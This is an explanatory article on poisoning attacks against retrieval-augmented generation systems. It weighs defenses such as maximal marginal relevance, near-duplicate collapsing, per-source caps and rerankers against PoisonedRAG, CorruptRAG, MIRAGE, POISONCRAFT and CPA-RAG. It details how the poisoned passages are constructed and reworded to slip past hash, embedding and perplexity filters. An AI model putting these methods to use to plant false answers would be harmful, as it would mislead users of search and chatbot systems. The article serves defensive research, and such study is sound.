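# Limiting similar passages in retrieved results as a defense against poisoned documents

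## How poisoned passages fill the retrieved list, and three rules that limit them

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions using a language model and a separate collection of documents. A search component fetches the few passages that best match the question, and the model writes its answer with those passages in its prompt. Companies use RAG to build chatbots over their internal files, and AI search products such as Perplexity do much the same with the open web. Operators can update the collection without retraining the model, but anyone who gets text into the collection can influence the answers.

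An attacker who wants the model to give a particular false answer will usually plant several passages that support it. One countermeasure is to limit how many similar passages reach the model. Three rules that do this are maximal marginal relevance, the removal of near-duplicates, and caps on the number of passages per source.

### From question to answer

*Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (Le Huy, Nguyen and Dang, 2026) describes the two flows of a RAG system. In the first, indexing, software splits each document into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. In the second, an embedding model turns a question into a vector, and the retriever compares it with the stored vectors, often by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. The k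 passages with the highest scores, called the top-k, go to the language model along with the question, and each of the k places is called a slot.

The simplest form of retrieval stops there, according to *Finding the Right Balance* (2026). Other systems first draw a longer ranked list, called the candidate pool, and choose the final k passages from it.

Plain top-k retrieval scores each passage against the question, not against the other passages, so five passages that repeat one claim each get a full score, even if one person wrote them all.

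### What the attacker can do

The standard threat model comes from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker picks a target question and a false answer, then adds a small number of texts to the collection. The attacker cannot read the rest of the collection or access the language model. In the harder "black-box" version, the attacker also cannot query the retriever. In the "white-box" version, the attacker knows the retriever's parameters but cannot change them.

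Adding documents can be easy. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, published posts about an invented concept through ordinary accounts on public websites, and 8 of 10 AI search platforms cited the posts within seven days. The concept was new to the web, so the posts didn't have to outrank accurate pages. The result shows that outsiders can get their posts cited, but it is weaker evidence that they can displace well-documented facts.

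A poisoned passage must reach the top-k and then cause the model to give the false answer. Zou and colleagues build each passage from two pieces of text, one for each purpose. In the black-box version, the first piece is the target question itself, because no other text is more similar to the query. GPT-4 writes the second piece, a short passage asserting the false answer. One such passage, for the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", describes Tim Cook leaving Apple to run OpenAI.

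Their tests on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with a collection of about 2.7 million texts, show that the attack worked best when the planted texts contained both the question and the false story. Planting only the question filled every retrieved slot with the attacker's texts but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. Planting only the false story filled about half the slots and produced the false answer 69% of the time. Planting both raised that rate to 97%. The answers came from PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, so these percentages describe an older generation of systems.

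### Five variants in five slots

Variants are poisoned passages that support the same false answer in different words. The table below shows an invented candidate pool for the OpenAI question, in which the attacker has planted five variants on two websites.

| Rank | Passage | Similarity to the question | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V1, false | 0.93 | A |
| 2 | V2, false, V1 with a few words changed | 0.92 | A |
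| 3 | V3, false, V1 with a few words changed | 0.91 | A |
| 4 | V4, false, written afresh | 0.90 | B |
| 5 | V5, false, written afresh | 0.89 | B |
| 6 | H1, correct | 0.86 | C |
| 7 | H2, correct | 0.84 | D |
| 8 | H3, correct | 0.81 | E |
| 9 | H4, correct | 0.80 | F |
| 10 | H5, correct | 0.78 | G |

With k = 5, the model receives only passages V1 to V5. The correct passages are still in the collection, but the highest-ranked of them is sixth. The five retrieved passages fully agree, and nothing in the model's input shows that anyone disputes them.

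Real attacks come close to this. With five planted texts and five slots, the black-box attack of Zou and colleagues took 96% of the slots on Natural Questions. A longer list leaves more room for unpoisoned passages. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, gave the retriever ten slots and planted five documents per query in SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. With a retriever that combines word matching and embeddings, all five planted documents reached the top ten on average, and the share of queries with at least one relevant document there fell from 66% to 55%. Attackers can also adjust to a longer list. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, use six passages per question, a number they chose so that the group would dominate ten slots.

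### The three rules

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) selects passages from the candidate pool after retrieval. It picks them one at a time, scoring each passage higher for relevance to the question and lower for similarity to passages already picked. In the table, V1 is picked first because no other passage scores higher. V2 and V3 then take a heavy penalty, and whether V4 is picked depends on the strength of the penalty and how close V4's embedding is to V1's. If the pool holds only k passages, MMR selects all of them, including the poisoned ones. Qdrant's *Diversity*, a tutorial from a maker of vector databases, illustrates this problem with five identical squares followed by a circle, a triangle and a diamond. When four results are requested, MMR returns four squares from a pool of four, but one square and the three other shapes from a pool of eight. Qdrant's software sets the pool equal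 to the number of results by default, so an operator who turns on MMR without enlarging the pool gets no protection.

Collapsing keeps one passage from each group of near-duplicates and drops the rest. Two passages count as near-duplicates when their similarity, in shared words or in embedding, exceeds a set threshold. An operator can collapse passages at indexing, as Le Huy and colleagues do. Their software compares each new passage with those already kept and discards it if it adds too little. The retriever then fills all k slots from what remains. Collapsing after retrieval leaves some of those slots empty. In the table, V2 and V3 are dropped as near-duplicates of V1. If the system fetched only five passages, the model receives the remaining three, all false. If it fetched the full pool of ten, H1 and H2 fill the empty slots.

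A per-source cap limits how many of the k passages may come from one site, author or document. Web search has used such caps for years. Google announced in 2019 that its top results would generally show no more than two listings from the same site (Newcomb, 2019, *Google Is Changing Its Search Results. Here’s What to Expect*). RAG software usually applies the cap by grouping retrieved passages by a label, such as the document's identifier, and keeping the best few from each group. A cap of one passage per website turns the table's top five into V1, V4, H1, H2 and H3.

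Caps need a large pool of candidates for the same reason collapsing does. Qdrant's *Grouping* gives the example of ten hits that all come from three documents. Trimming them to one per document leaves three results, and getting more takes another search. Qdrant can avoid this by grouping during the search, so that a request for ten groups returns ten documents. Chroma's *How Grouping Works* describes a database where the user has to set a high enough search limit beforehand, because that limit fixes the pool before grouping starts.

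### A bound on the attacker's share

If a rule sorts the attacker's passages into g groups and allows at most c slots per group, those passages can take at most g × c slots (and never more than k). In the table, collapsing produces three groups, {V1, V2, V3}, {V4} and {V5}, and allows one slot each, so the limit is three. With a cap of one per website, there are two groups, so the limit is two. Raising the cap to two per website puts the attacker back at four of the five slots.

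The bound holds strictly for collapsing and for caps, but it is only a guide for MMR, which applies a penalty and has no fixed c. MMR can still select a second copy if the copy's relevance outweighs the penalty or if the pool contains nothing better.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, prove a bound closely related to the one here with c = 1. They consider an AI agent that checks several sources before taking an action such as paying an invoice. If each independently controlled source gets one vote, an attacker gets at most one vote for each source it controls, however many records those sources issue. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a record's origin, which the open web does not guarantee.

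Because g × c is at least 1 whenever c is at least 1, a rule that keeps one passage from each group still leaves room for a poisoned one. Only c = 0 prevents this, and it requires knowing which group to discard. *GuardRAG* (2026) tries to do this by removing whole clusters that look suspicious, but it risks removing honest passages that closely agree.

Second, the attacker can raise g. To get around collapsing, the attacker rewords the passages. A word-overlap filter that catches every group of plain copies catches none of Lee and Kim's groups of variants, because the variants share so few words. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) designs the poisoned passages as a set, varying document style and argument as well as vocabulary. To get around a per-source cap, the attacker needs more sources, which can be cheap. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing vendor $14, and within 28 minutes the vendor had placed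 13 posts about a made-up research topic on five public platforms. Under a cap of one passage per platform, those posts could fill five slots if they ranked high enough.

An attacker can also get around the rules without changing g, by filling the pool. Suppose the attacker plants N passages and all of them rank above the honest ones. A pool of n passages then contains n − N honest ones. To fill all k slots, the system needs those plus the g × c poisoned passages that survive the rule, so n must be at least k + N − g × c. For collapsing, the values in the table give 5 + 5 − 3 = 7. By default, LangChain's *max_marginal_relevance_search* returns four documents from a pool of 20, while the pool in OpenSearch's *Vector search with MMR reranking* is three times the number of results. Twenty copies that outrank every honest passage would fill LangChain's pool, and MMR would have to give all four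 slots to the attacker. Collapsing would cut the twenty to one, but the model would then read only that passage. Making plain copies takes the attacker almost no effort, so the size of the pool matters about as much as the rule.

Filters can also remove legitimate passages, so the system must retrieve even more candidates. Sung and colleagues tested a different kind of filter, one that rejects documents containing too many of the question's words. It went down a list of 50 retrieved documents until ten passed. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, fewer than ten of the 50 passed for 3.4% to 4.0% of queries.

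### Three ways to measure the damage

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Studies differ in how they match answers. Zou and colleagues count a success when the false answer appears anywhere in the model's output. When they read the outputs themselves, their results mostly agreed with this count, though the rate for GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%. Lee and Kim use a stricter test, which requires an exact match with a listed form of the answer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, warn against ranking the rates reported in different papers, since attackers' budgets and access also differ.

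Exposure is the share of questions for which at least one poisoned passage reaches the top-k, so a question with one poisoned passage counts the same as a question with five. Slot share is the average fraction of the k slots that poisoned passages hold. Zou and colleagues call this Precision. If p poisoned passages reach the top-k for a question, that question adds 1 to the exposure count when p ≥ 1 and contributes p/k to the slot share.

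A rule can therefore cut slot share sharply without reducing exposure. With the full pool of ten in the table, collapsing lowers the attacker's slot share from 100% to 60%, and the cap of one passage per website lowers it to 40%. Exposure stays at 100% because both rules keep V1. MMR keeps it too, since MMR starts with the most relevant passage and the attacker wrote V1 to be the most relevant.

Sung and colleagues found this pattern when they applied MMR to a pool of 50. Exposure stayed at 100% on SciFact and 91% on NFCorpus. Ranking quality under attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant documents near the top, rose from 0.183 to 0.234 on SciFact and barely changed on NFCorpus. MMR therefore moved honest evidence up the list on SciFact, but it didn't keep poisoned passages out on either collection. The experiment covers only retrieval, and they state that exposure is not the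 same as a successful attack. A model that reads one false passage beside four correct ones may well answer correctly, in which case the question counts toward exposure but not toward ASR.

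## How attack success changes with the number of poisoned and correct passages

The three rules work by changing how many slots poisoned and correct passages fill. How much that helps depends on how often a model gives the false answer after reading one, three, or five poisoned passages, and on what the remaining slots contain.

### What each poisoned passage adds

Zou and colleagues fixed the list at five passages and varied how many were poisoned. They picked the poisoned passages at random from those they had written for each question. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of their black-box attack on 100 questions from each of three collections. HotpotQA's questions need facts from more than one text, and MS-MARCO's come from Bing searches. PaLM 2 wrote the answers.

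| Poisoned passages among five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Averaged over the three collections, the first poisoned passage raises ASR by 49 percentage points, the second by 20, the third by 14, the fourth by 8 and the fifth by 9. Limiting the attacker to three poisoned passages instead of five therefore lowers ASR only from almost 100% to 82%. Even with a limit of one, the attack still succeeds about half the time.

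One passage is this effective because Zou and colleagues design each passage to work alone. After GPT-4 writes a false story, a model answers the question with only that story as context. If the model doesn't give the false answer, GPT-4 writes another story, up to 50 attempts (the average was below three). They reason that a passage that succeeds by itself is more likely to succeed beside other passages. GPT-4 writes each passage separately and the wording differs every time, so a filter for exact duplicates changed nothing.

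PaLM 2 is no longer available. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran the attack with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. With five poisoned passages planted per question, ASR on Natural Questions was 62%, compared with the original 97%. Part of the gap comes from the quality of the poisoned passages, which GPT-4o mini also wrote in that run. When the stronger GPT-4.1 wrote them and GPT-4o mini still answered, ASR rose to 84%, even though the passages filled slightly fewer of the retrieved slots. The answering model also matters. All ten that Zhang and colleagues tested were vulnerable, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted much better than the rest.

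The exact percentages in the table are therefore specific to one old model. The diminishing returns seem more likely to hold for other models, since a newer experiment found that extra poisoned documents raised attack success even less. In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) attacked a system that answered biomedical questions with GPT-4o mini. With one poisoned document in the collection, the model gave the false answer in 78% of the cases where the retriever returned that document. With five paraphrased versions, the figure was 90%. A filter that always reduced the five versions to one would lower that figure by about 12 percentage points.

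### Longer lists

An operator can also reduce the attacker's share by raising k. Zou and colleagues planted five poisoned passages and found that ASR stays high up to k = 5 and then falls, because every additional passage is unpoisoned. At k = 50, the poisoned passages make up about 10% of the list, and ASR on HotpotQA is 41%, down from 99% at k = 5. With one poisoned passage among five, a 20% share, ASR on the same collection was 54%. So the attacker's share of the list seems to predict success better than the number of poisoned passages.

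The attacker can respond by planting more poisoned passages. When 50 passages were retrieved (k = 50), this raised the attack success rate (ASR) again. At k = 5, ASR levelled off once there were five poisoned passages, because no slots remained. If a rule removes some of the retrieved passages, extra variants become useful even at k = 5 because they can fill the freed slots.

Chen and colleagues raised k in an experiment on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. They ran 1,000 trials, each with one question and one poisoned document. Their attack success rate (ASR) counts only the trials in which the retriever returned the poisoned document. The last column multiplies ASR by the retrieval rate to give the number of false answers over all trials.

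| k | Trials in which the retriever returned the document | ASR in those trials | False answers in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 757 | 78% | 593 |
| 10 | 859 | 68% | 585 |
| 20 | 951 | 63% | 597 |

With a longer list, the document was retrieved more often but was less persuasive, and the two effects cancelled out. The same happened when Chen and colleagues ran the black-box attack of Zou and colleagues on these questions with one document, where the counts work out to 392, 389 and 401. In the HotpotQA experiment, by contrast, the poisoned passages already filled the top of the list, so a longer list could only dilute them. Raising k probably helps most against attackers whose passages already rank first and does little against those whose passages rank near the cutoff.

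The effect of retrieving more passages also depends on what those passages contain. On Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks stayed highly effective whatever the value of k. They explain that few passages in that collection contain the correct answer, so increasing k mostly adds irrelevant text.

### Attacks that need only one passage

Some attackers plant a single passage per question. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, describe one such attack, CorruptRAG, from the 2025 paper *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Its passage contains the target question, which helps retrieval, and a text that mentions both the correct answer and the false one. In one version the text follows a fixed template, and in the other a language model rewrites it as ordinary factual prose. On Natural Questions with Llama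 3 8B, a small open-weight model, Yang and colleagues measured an ASR of 86% for the template and 85% for the rewritten version. The black-box attack of Zou and colleagues reached 73% in the same test.

MIRAGE, Chen and colleagues' attack, also uses one document, and the attacker doesn't know what users will ask. MIRAGE starts from a genuine document on the subject and changes the facts. It then adds the kinds of questions people are likely to ask and revises the text using feedback from stand-in models. In the trials above with k = 5, the attack produced the false answer 59% of the time.

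Rules against repetition don't help against a single poisoned passage, because it has no copies to remove. MMR may even help the attacker. If four correct passages closely resemble each other, MMR penalizes three of them heavily, but it only slightly penalizes a false passage that resembles none of them.

Collapsing near-duplicates can also fail against an attack like MIRAGE, which preserves the tone and structure of a genuine document. Similarity scores don't measure whether two texts agree on the facts, so if the poisoned version resembles its source closely enough, the filter will group them and may keep the poisoned one.

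An attack that uses only one poisoned passage fails if a defense keeps that passage out of the final results. Yang and colleagues added a reranker, a second model that reads the question and each candidate passage together and reorders the pool. They trained it only on ordinary documents and appended the question to every candidate before reranking, so that poisoned passages gained no advantage from already containing it. ASR fell to about 27% for the rewritten version of CorruptRAG with either of the two rerankers they tested. For the template version, it fell to 3% with one reranker and 7% with the other.

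A reranker can lower the rank of a single false passage because it scores each passage against the question and doesn't need a second copy for comparison. Reranking isn't a complete defense either, since Yang and colleagues later built an attack on the reranker itself, which combines authoritative wording with small character changes to about 1% of the text. They report strong results even when the attacker can plant only one document.

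### What correct passages are worth

In one of the failed attacks that Zou and colleagues describe, a poisoned passage credited the carol "What Child Is This?" to John Newton, while an unpoisoned passage credited it to William Chatterton Dix. GPT-4 received both passages and answered correctly.

Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of protection on a larger scale. For each target question, they had GPT-4o mini write extra texts supporting the correct answer and added either 5 or 30 of them to the collection. The retriever still returned five passages. The table shows the results on Natural Questions for the black-box attack of Zou and colleagues and the rewritten version of CorruptRAG. The retrieval scores imply that both attacks used five planted passages per question, so the CorruptRAG figures here don't describe a single-passage attack.

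| | Original collection | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues: slot share | 96% | 48% | 19% |
| Zou and colleagues: ASR | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG: slot share | 95% | 40% | 17% |
| CorruptRAG: ASR | 88% | 50% | 20% |

The pattern held on all five question sets in the benchmark, for every attack designed to produce a specific false answer. The added texts also restored correct answers. Under Zou and colleagues' attack, the system answered 27% of the questions correctly with the original collection, 65% with five texts added and 89% with thirty.

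Losing slots can't explain the whole drop in ASR. After the researchers added five correct texts, Zou and colleagues' poisoned passages still filled more than two of the five slots on average, but ASR was only 11%. In the PaLM 2 experiment, two poisoned passages among five produced an ASR of 76%. The two studies use different models and match answers differently, but GPT-4o mini gave the false answer to 62% of the questions when poisoned passages filled nearly every slot, so it isn't immune to them.

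A likelier reason is the kind of passage that filled the other slots. With the original Natural Questions collection and no attack, the retriever returns only one correct text for most questions, so a slot that the attacker loses usually goes to a passage that doesn't settle the question. In the expanded collections, the slot tends to go to a passage that contradicts the attacker's answer. Removing a poisoned passage therefore helps the defense much more when a correct passage replaces it.

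CorruptRAG remained more effective. With 40% of the slots, it produced the false answer for half of the questions. After the researchers added 30 correct texts, it held less than one slot on average on Natural Questions but still succeeded on 20% of the questions. On MS-MARCO, it kept nearly half the slots and succeeded on 44%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its design, which aims to make each passage as effective as possible.

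These expanded collections probably overstate how much agreement among honest sources protects in practice. Zhang and colleagues put the target question at the start of every added text, which is also how the black-box attack gets its passages to the top of the ranking. Honest authors usually don't know the exact question and wouldn't often open with it, so their pages would displace fewer poisoned passages.

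Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. They kept one poisoned document in the collection and raised the number of correct documents from one to five by adding paraphrases of the first, with k = 5 throughout. ASR fell from 78% to 63% when the attack targeted a single fact, and from 47% to 38% when one document had to falsify a whole set of facts.

Those percentages again cover only the trials where the retriever returned the poisoned document, which happened less often as the number of correct documents grew. Over all trials, the attack's success rate on single facts therefore fell from 59% to below 48%. That is a real gain, but the 63% success rate when the poisoned document was retrieved is still high, given that four correct documents may have appeared beside it.

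In two demonstrations, GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, trusted a single document over better sources. For one of them, Chen and colleagues wrote a false report of a plane crash in Pennsylvania, with invented citations to official bulletins, and put it on a website they controlled. GPT-5 noticed that the report conflicted with Reuters but preferred it, and suggested that the Reuters account was an early version of events. The researchers added the page to the search candidates themselves, and two selected cases can't establish a success rate. The demonstrations suggest, however, that a model may give more weight to apparent detail and official sourcing than to the outlet's reputation.

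### When a rule removes the truth as well

Having several correct passages that agree gives some protection against poisoned ones, and a rule against similar passages can remove it. Suppose a pool holds three poisoned near-duplicates, four correct near-duplicates and five other passages that don't answer the question. After collapsing the near-duplicates, the system fills the free slots from further down the pool. The table below shows this case and some variations. "False share" means the poisoned fraction of the passages that answer the question.

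| Situation | Slots before collapsing | Slots after collapsing | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 5, poisoned passages rank first | 3 false, 2 correct | 1 false, 1 correct, 3 other | 60% → 50% |
| k = 7, poisoned passages rank first | 3 false, 4 correct | 1 false, 1 correct, 5 other | 43% → 50% |
| k = 5, correct passages rank first | 1 false, 4 correct | 1 false, 1 correct, 3 other | 20% → 50% |
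| k = 5, poisoned passages rank first, but the attacker has reworded them and the filter misses them | 3 false, 2 correct | 3 false, 1 correct, 1 other | 60% → 75% |
| k = 5, poisoned passages rank first, but different people wrote the correct passages and the filter leaves them alone | 3 false, 2 correct | 1 false, 4 correct | 60% → 20% |

With the same seven passages competing, the same filter lowers the false share by 40 points in one case and raises it by 30 in another. Let p and h be the numbers of slots that poisoned and correct passages hold before filtering, and p′ and h′ the numbers after it. The false share falls when p′/(p′ + h′) < p/(p + h). If both kinds of passage start with at least one slot, this simplifies to p′/p < h′/h, so the filter helps when poisoned passages keep a smaller fraction of their slots than correct passages do.

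When the poisoned passages rank highest, collapsing similar passages at k = 5 keeps a third of the poisoned passages and half of the correct ones, which helps the defense a little. At k = 7, it keeps only a quarter of the correct passages and hurts the defense, because the filter removes the two extra correct passages that the longer list would have added.

The attacker has some control over which case applies. Rewording a poisoned passage takes one more request to a language model. Honest publishers have no reason to reword their text, and many repeat it word for word, as when newspapers reprint an agency report or a company keeps several versions of one manual. An attacker who knows about the filter can therefore make it more likely that only correct passages are removed as duplicates. When several independent accounts give the correct answer, the filter keeps them and works as intended.

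The share of retrieved passages that are poisoned only roughly predicts the model's answer. In the PaLM 2 experiment, one poisoned passage among five still succeeded about half the time. A model may also give less weight to a near-copy than to a reworded passage. If so, removing near-copies of correct passages helps the attack less than you would expect from the table.

Zhang and colleagues saw a more severe form of this problem in TrustRAG, a defense that clusters the retrieved passages, removes those that look poisoned, and has the model answer from the rest and its own knowledge. TrustRAG cut the ASR of Zou and colleagues' black-box attack on Natural Questions from 62% to 5%. But Zhang and colleagues found in its logs that it often discarded all five retrieved passages even when all were benign. In many settings, accuracy fell well below its level with no attack or defense, usually by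 more than 20%, and the drop was clearest in the collections with added correct texts. Collapsing should reduce accuracy less, because it always keeps one passage from a group, whereas TrustRAG can discard the whole group.

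## Duplicate removal against PoisonedRAG, POISONCRAFT and CPA-RAG

Duplicate removal limits an attacker only if the filter recognizes the poisoned variants as duplicates, which depends on how it compares texts. Most published tests of duplicate removal against poisoning use filters that catch only identical texts. One test uses embeddings instead and gets a different result.

### Three ways to compare two texts

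The strictest comparison is an exact match. Software runs each text through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number, and removes texts whose numbers match. Identical texts always produce the same number, but adding one comma changes it completely. Exact matching of whole documents is simple and takes little computation (*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, 2024).

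A looser comparison measures word overlap. Software turns each text into a set of words, or of short word sequences, and computes the Jaccard similarity of the two sets:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity is the number of items two sets share, divided by the number of distinct items across both sets. It equals 1 when the sets are the same and 0 when they share nothing.

The third comparison is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which can be high even when the texts share few words. Three invented sentences show how the methods differ:

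- M1: The museum opens at nine on weekdays and closes at six.
- M2: The museum opens at nine on weekdays and shuts at six.
- M3: Visitors can enter the gallery from 9 a.m. until 6 p.m., Monday to Friday.

| Compared with M1 | SHA-256 | Jaccard, single words | Jaccard, three-word sequences | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of M1 | Match | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M2 | No match | 0.82 | 0.50 | Very high |
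| M3 | No match | 0.04 | 0 | Probably high |

With a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, M2 counts as a duplicate if the software compares single words but not if it compares three-word sequences, because one changed word changes three sequences. The effect is smaller in longer texts. In a 100-word passage, one changed word typically leaves the three-word score at about 0.94. Only embeddings have much chance of catching M3, and the right threshold depends on the embedding model. A cosine similarity of 0.8 may indicate a close paraphrase in one model and a shared topic in another.

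Computing Jaccard similarity for every pair is slow, since a million passages form about 500 billion pairs. MinHash estimates it quickly. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reduces each document's five-word sequences to a signature of 9,000 numbers. The probability that two signatures agree at any given position equals the documents' Jaccard similarity, s. Each signature is divided into 450 blocks of 20 numbers, and a pair of documents is flagged if at least one whole block agrees. One block agrees with probability s²⁰, so the chance of flagging the pair is 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰. This chance is 99.5% at s = 0.8, 30% at 0.7 and under 2% at 0.6, which is close to a sharp cutoff. A slower comparison then checks the flagged pairs.

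Lee and colleagues needed this method because exact matching misses many duplicates even when nobody is trying to evade it. RealNews, a collection of news articles, had already been deduplicated by matching the first 100 characters of each article, but MinHash still identified 13.6% of its articles as near-duplicates. In another news collection, two copies of one story differed only at the start, where one had a place name and the other had "(AP)".

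These methods suit copied text. Of the documents that MinHash removed from C4, a large web collection, 77% contained a run of at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that appeared verbatim elsewhere in the collection. Lee and colleagues reason that two documents rarely express an idea identically unless one derives from the other or both quote the same source. But an attacker with a language model can produce five texts that make the same claim without copying.

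### Which passages survive

After retrieval, a filter usually removes duplicates greedily. It keeps the highest-ranked passage, drops every lower-ranked passage that is too similar to it, then repeats this with the next remaining passage.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and the cosine similarity is 0.85 between passages A and B, 0.85 between B and C, and 0.60 between A and C. If A ranks first and C last, the filter keeps A and C and drops B. If B ranks first, it drops A and C.

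Some filters instead link every matching pair and treat everything connected by links as one group. Lee and colleagues do this, and *The Nordic Pile* (2023), which describes a collection of Nordic-language training text, does the same and keeps one document per group. With this method, A, B and C form a single group in any order, even though the similarity between A and C is well below the threshold. This is called chaining. If A and B, and B and C, both have a cosine similarity exactly at a threshold t, the similarity of A and C can be as low as 2t² − 1, which is 0.28 for t = 0.8. Longer chains can join passages that are even less similar. The largest group that Lee and colleagues found in C4 contained 250,933 documents.

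Chaining can help against poisoning because it may reduce five loosely related variants to one, where greedy collapsing would keep two or three. But it can also merge legitimate passages that answer different questions. An attacker could try to exploit this by planting a passage that resembles both a false passage and a correct one. All three would then form one group, and if the false passage ranked highest, the correct one would be removed.

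Even a directly matching pair may contain different facts. One pair in C4 is two nearly identical flight advertisements, one for Halifax to Basel and the other for Maui to Dubrovnik. Removing either from training data is harmless, but a travel chatbot would lose information about a route.

### Hash filters against generated text

Zou and colleagues tested a SHA-256 filter against PoisonedRAG, their own attack. They hashed every text in the poisoned collection and removed those with matching hashes. With or without the filter, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of questions in Natural Questions, 99% in HotpotQA and 91% in MS-MARCO. The white-box results were also unchanged, at 97%, 94% and 90%. The filter didn't reduce the attacker's share of the slots either.

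GPT-4 worded each false story differently, so no hashes matched. The black-box passages for a question all begin with that question, but their hashes still differ because a hash covers the whole text.

In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) later found a small benefit from a hash filter when they ran PoisonedRAG against a system that used GPT-3.5. The system answered no questions correctly without a defense, but with the filter it answered 13% correctly on Natural Questions, 17% on HotpotQA and 21% on MS-MARCO. The filter removes only identical texts, so some of the poisoned passages in that run were probably exact copies.

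*Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes MutedRAG, an attack that plants text meant to trigger a model's safety rules so that it refuses to answer. A SHA-256 duplicate filter failed again because every malicious text was unique, even though the texts follow a consistent format.

The POISONCRAFT attack (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a more revealing case because its documents share so much text. The attacker doesn't know what users will ask and wants the model to recommend a particular website whatever the question. Each document begins with an instruction of about 20 words to recommend the site, followed by ten words that are common in questions and an ending of roughly 50 to 85 tokens that software has optimized to match many questions. The attacker plants enough documents to equal 0.5% of the collection, or about 13,400 for Natural Questions.

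With the Contriever retriever and GPT-4o mini, the model recommended the site for 32% of test questions on Natural Questions and 96% on HotpotQA. With SimCSE as the retriever, the figures were 15% and 68%. Removing texts with matching SHA-256 hashes did not change any of these percentages.

Shao and colleagues conclude that the result exposes a weakness in filters that look for redundancy or templates. The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because a hash filter doesn't look for templates. A rule that searched for 20 identical words in a row would probably match nearly every pair of POISONCRAFT documents.

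Ordinary word overlap might not catch them, though. If two documents share their first 32 words and have different 50-word endings, they have 30 three-word sequences in common out of 130, a Jaccard similarity of 0.23. Some pairs should score much higher, because each optimization run changes one token at a time and saves its four best versions, which may differ by only a few tokens. A near-duplicate filter could plausibly reduce those four to one, but versions from other runs would remain.

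The same calculation suggests that word overlap would miss PoisonedRAG's passages. If two passages each contain the same six-word question followed by a 30-word story, and the stories share no three-word sequences, the repeated question gives the passages a Jaccard similarity of only 0.06. Real stories about the same false answer would share some names and phrases, but the passages would need far more overlap to reach 0.8.

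A hash filter removes poisoned texts only if the attacker planted identical copies. All four papers used generated or optimized text, so the filter had little or nothing to remove. Their results show that exact matching doesn't stop such attacks, but they don't show whether a Jaccard threshold of 0.5 or a cosine threshold of 0.8 would.

### An embedding filter at 0.8

*CPA-RAG* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a looser filter. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of poisoned texts and drops any text that scores 0.8 or higher against one it has already kept.

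CPA-RAG is an attack designed partly to avoid this kind of filter. Several language models write the false texts from varied prompts, then repeatedly rewrite them under instructions to work the target question naturally into the text instead of putting it at the start. After each rewrite, software checks that the text still resembles the question and still makes a stand-in model give the false answer.

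Li and colleagues also report the repetition rate, which is the share of text pairs that reach the threshold, and perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict.

| Text | Repetition rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 0.16 | 49 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0.63 | 63 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 0.23 | 488 |
| CPA-RAG | 0.33 | 43 |

The embedding filter finds duplicates that the hash filter missed. In the test, it reduced ASR by 19.2% for PoisonedRAG and 6.5% for CPA-RAG. Black-box PoisonedRAG had succeeded on at least 83% of questions when GPT-4o read five retrieved passages, so it would still succeed on most questions after a reduction of that size.

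The diminishing returns described earlier help explain why such a high repetition rate led to such a modest reduction. Five texts form ten pairs, so a repetition rate near 0.63 means that about six pairs match. This could happen if four texts all resemble one another and the fifth differs from them. Greedy collapsing would then keep two texts. In the PaLM 2 experiment, two poisoned passages among five still produced the false answer for 64% to 76% of questions.

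The experiment probably overstates how well the filter would work in practice, because it compares only the poisoned texts with one another. A real filter would have to compare all the retrieved texts, since they aren't labeled as poisoned or natural. The natural texts had a repetition rate of 0.16 at the same threshold, so the filter would sometimes remove them too, and the reported reductions in ASR don't account for that loss.

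White-box PoisonedRAG has a low repetition rate because software optimizes part of each passage, which leaves strings of odd words. Those strings make the text easy to catch with a perplexity filter. Removing texts with a perplexity above 100 cut the white-box attack's success rate to below 10%, while CPA-RAG still succeeded 92% of the time. Avoiding both filters takes little extra time. A CPA-RAG document takes about 20 seconds and eight calls to language models, compared with 17 seconds and one call for black-box PoisonedRAG.

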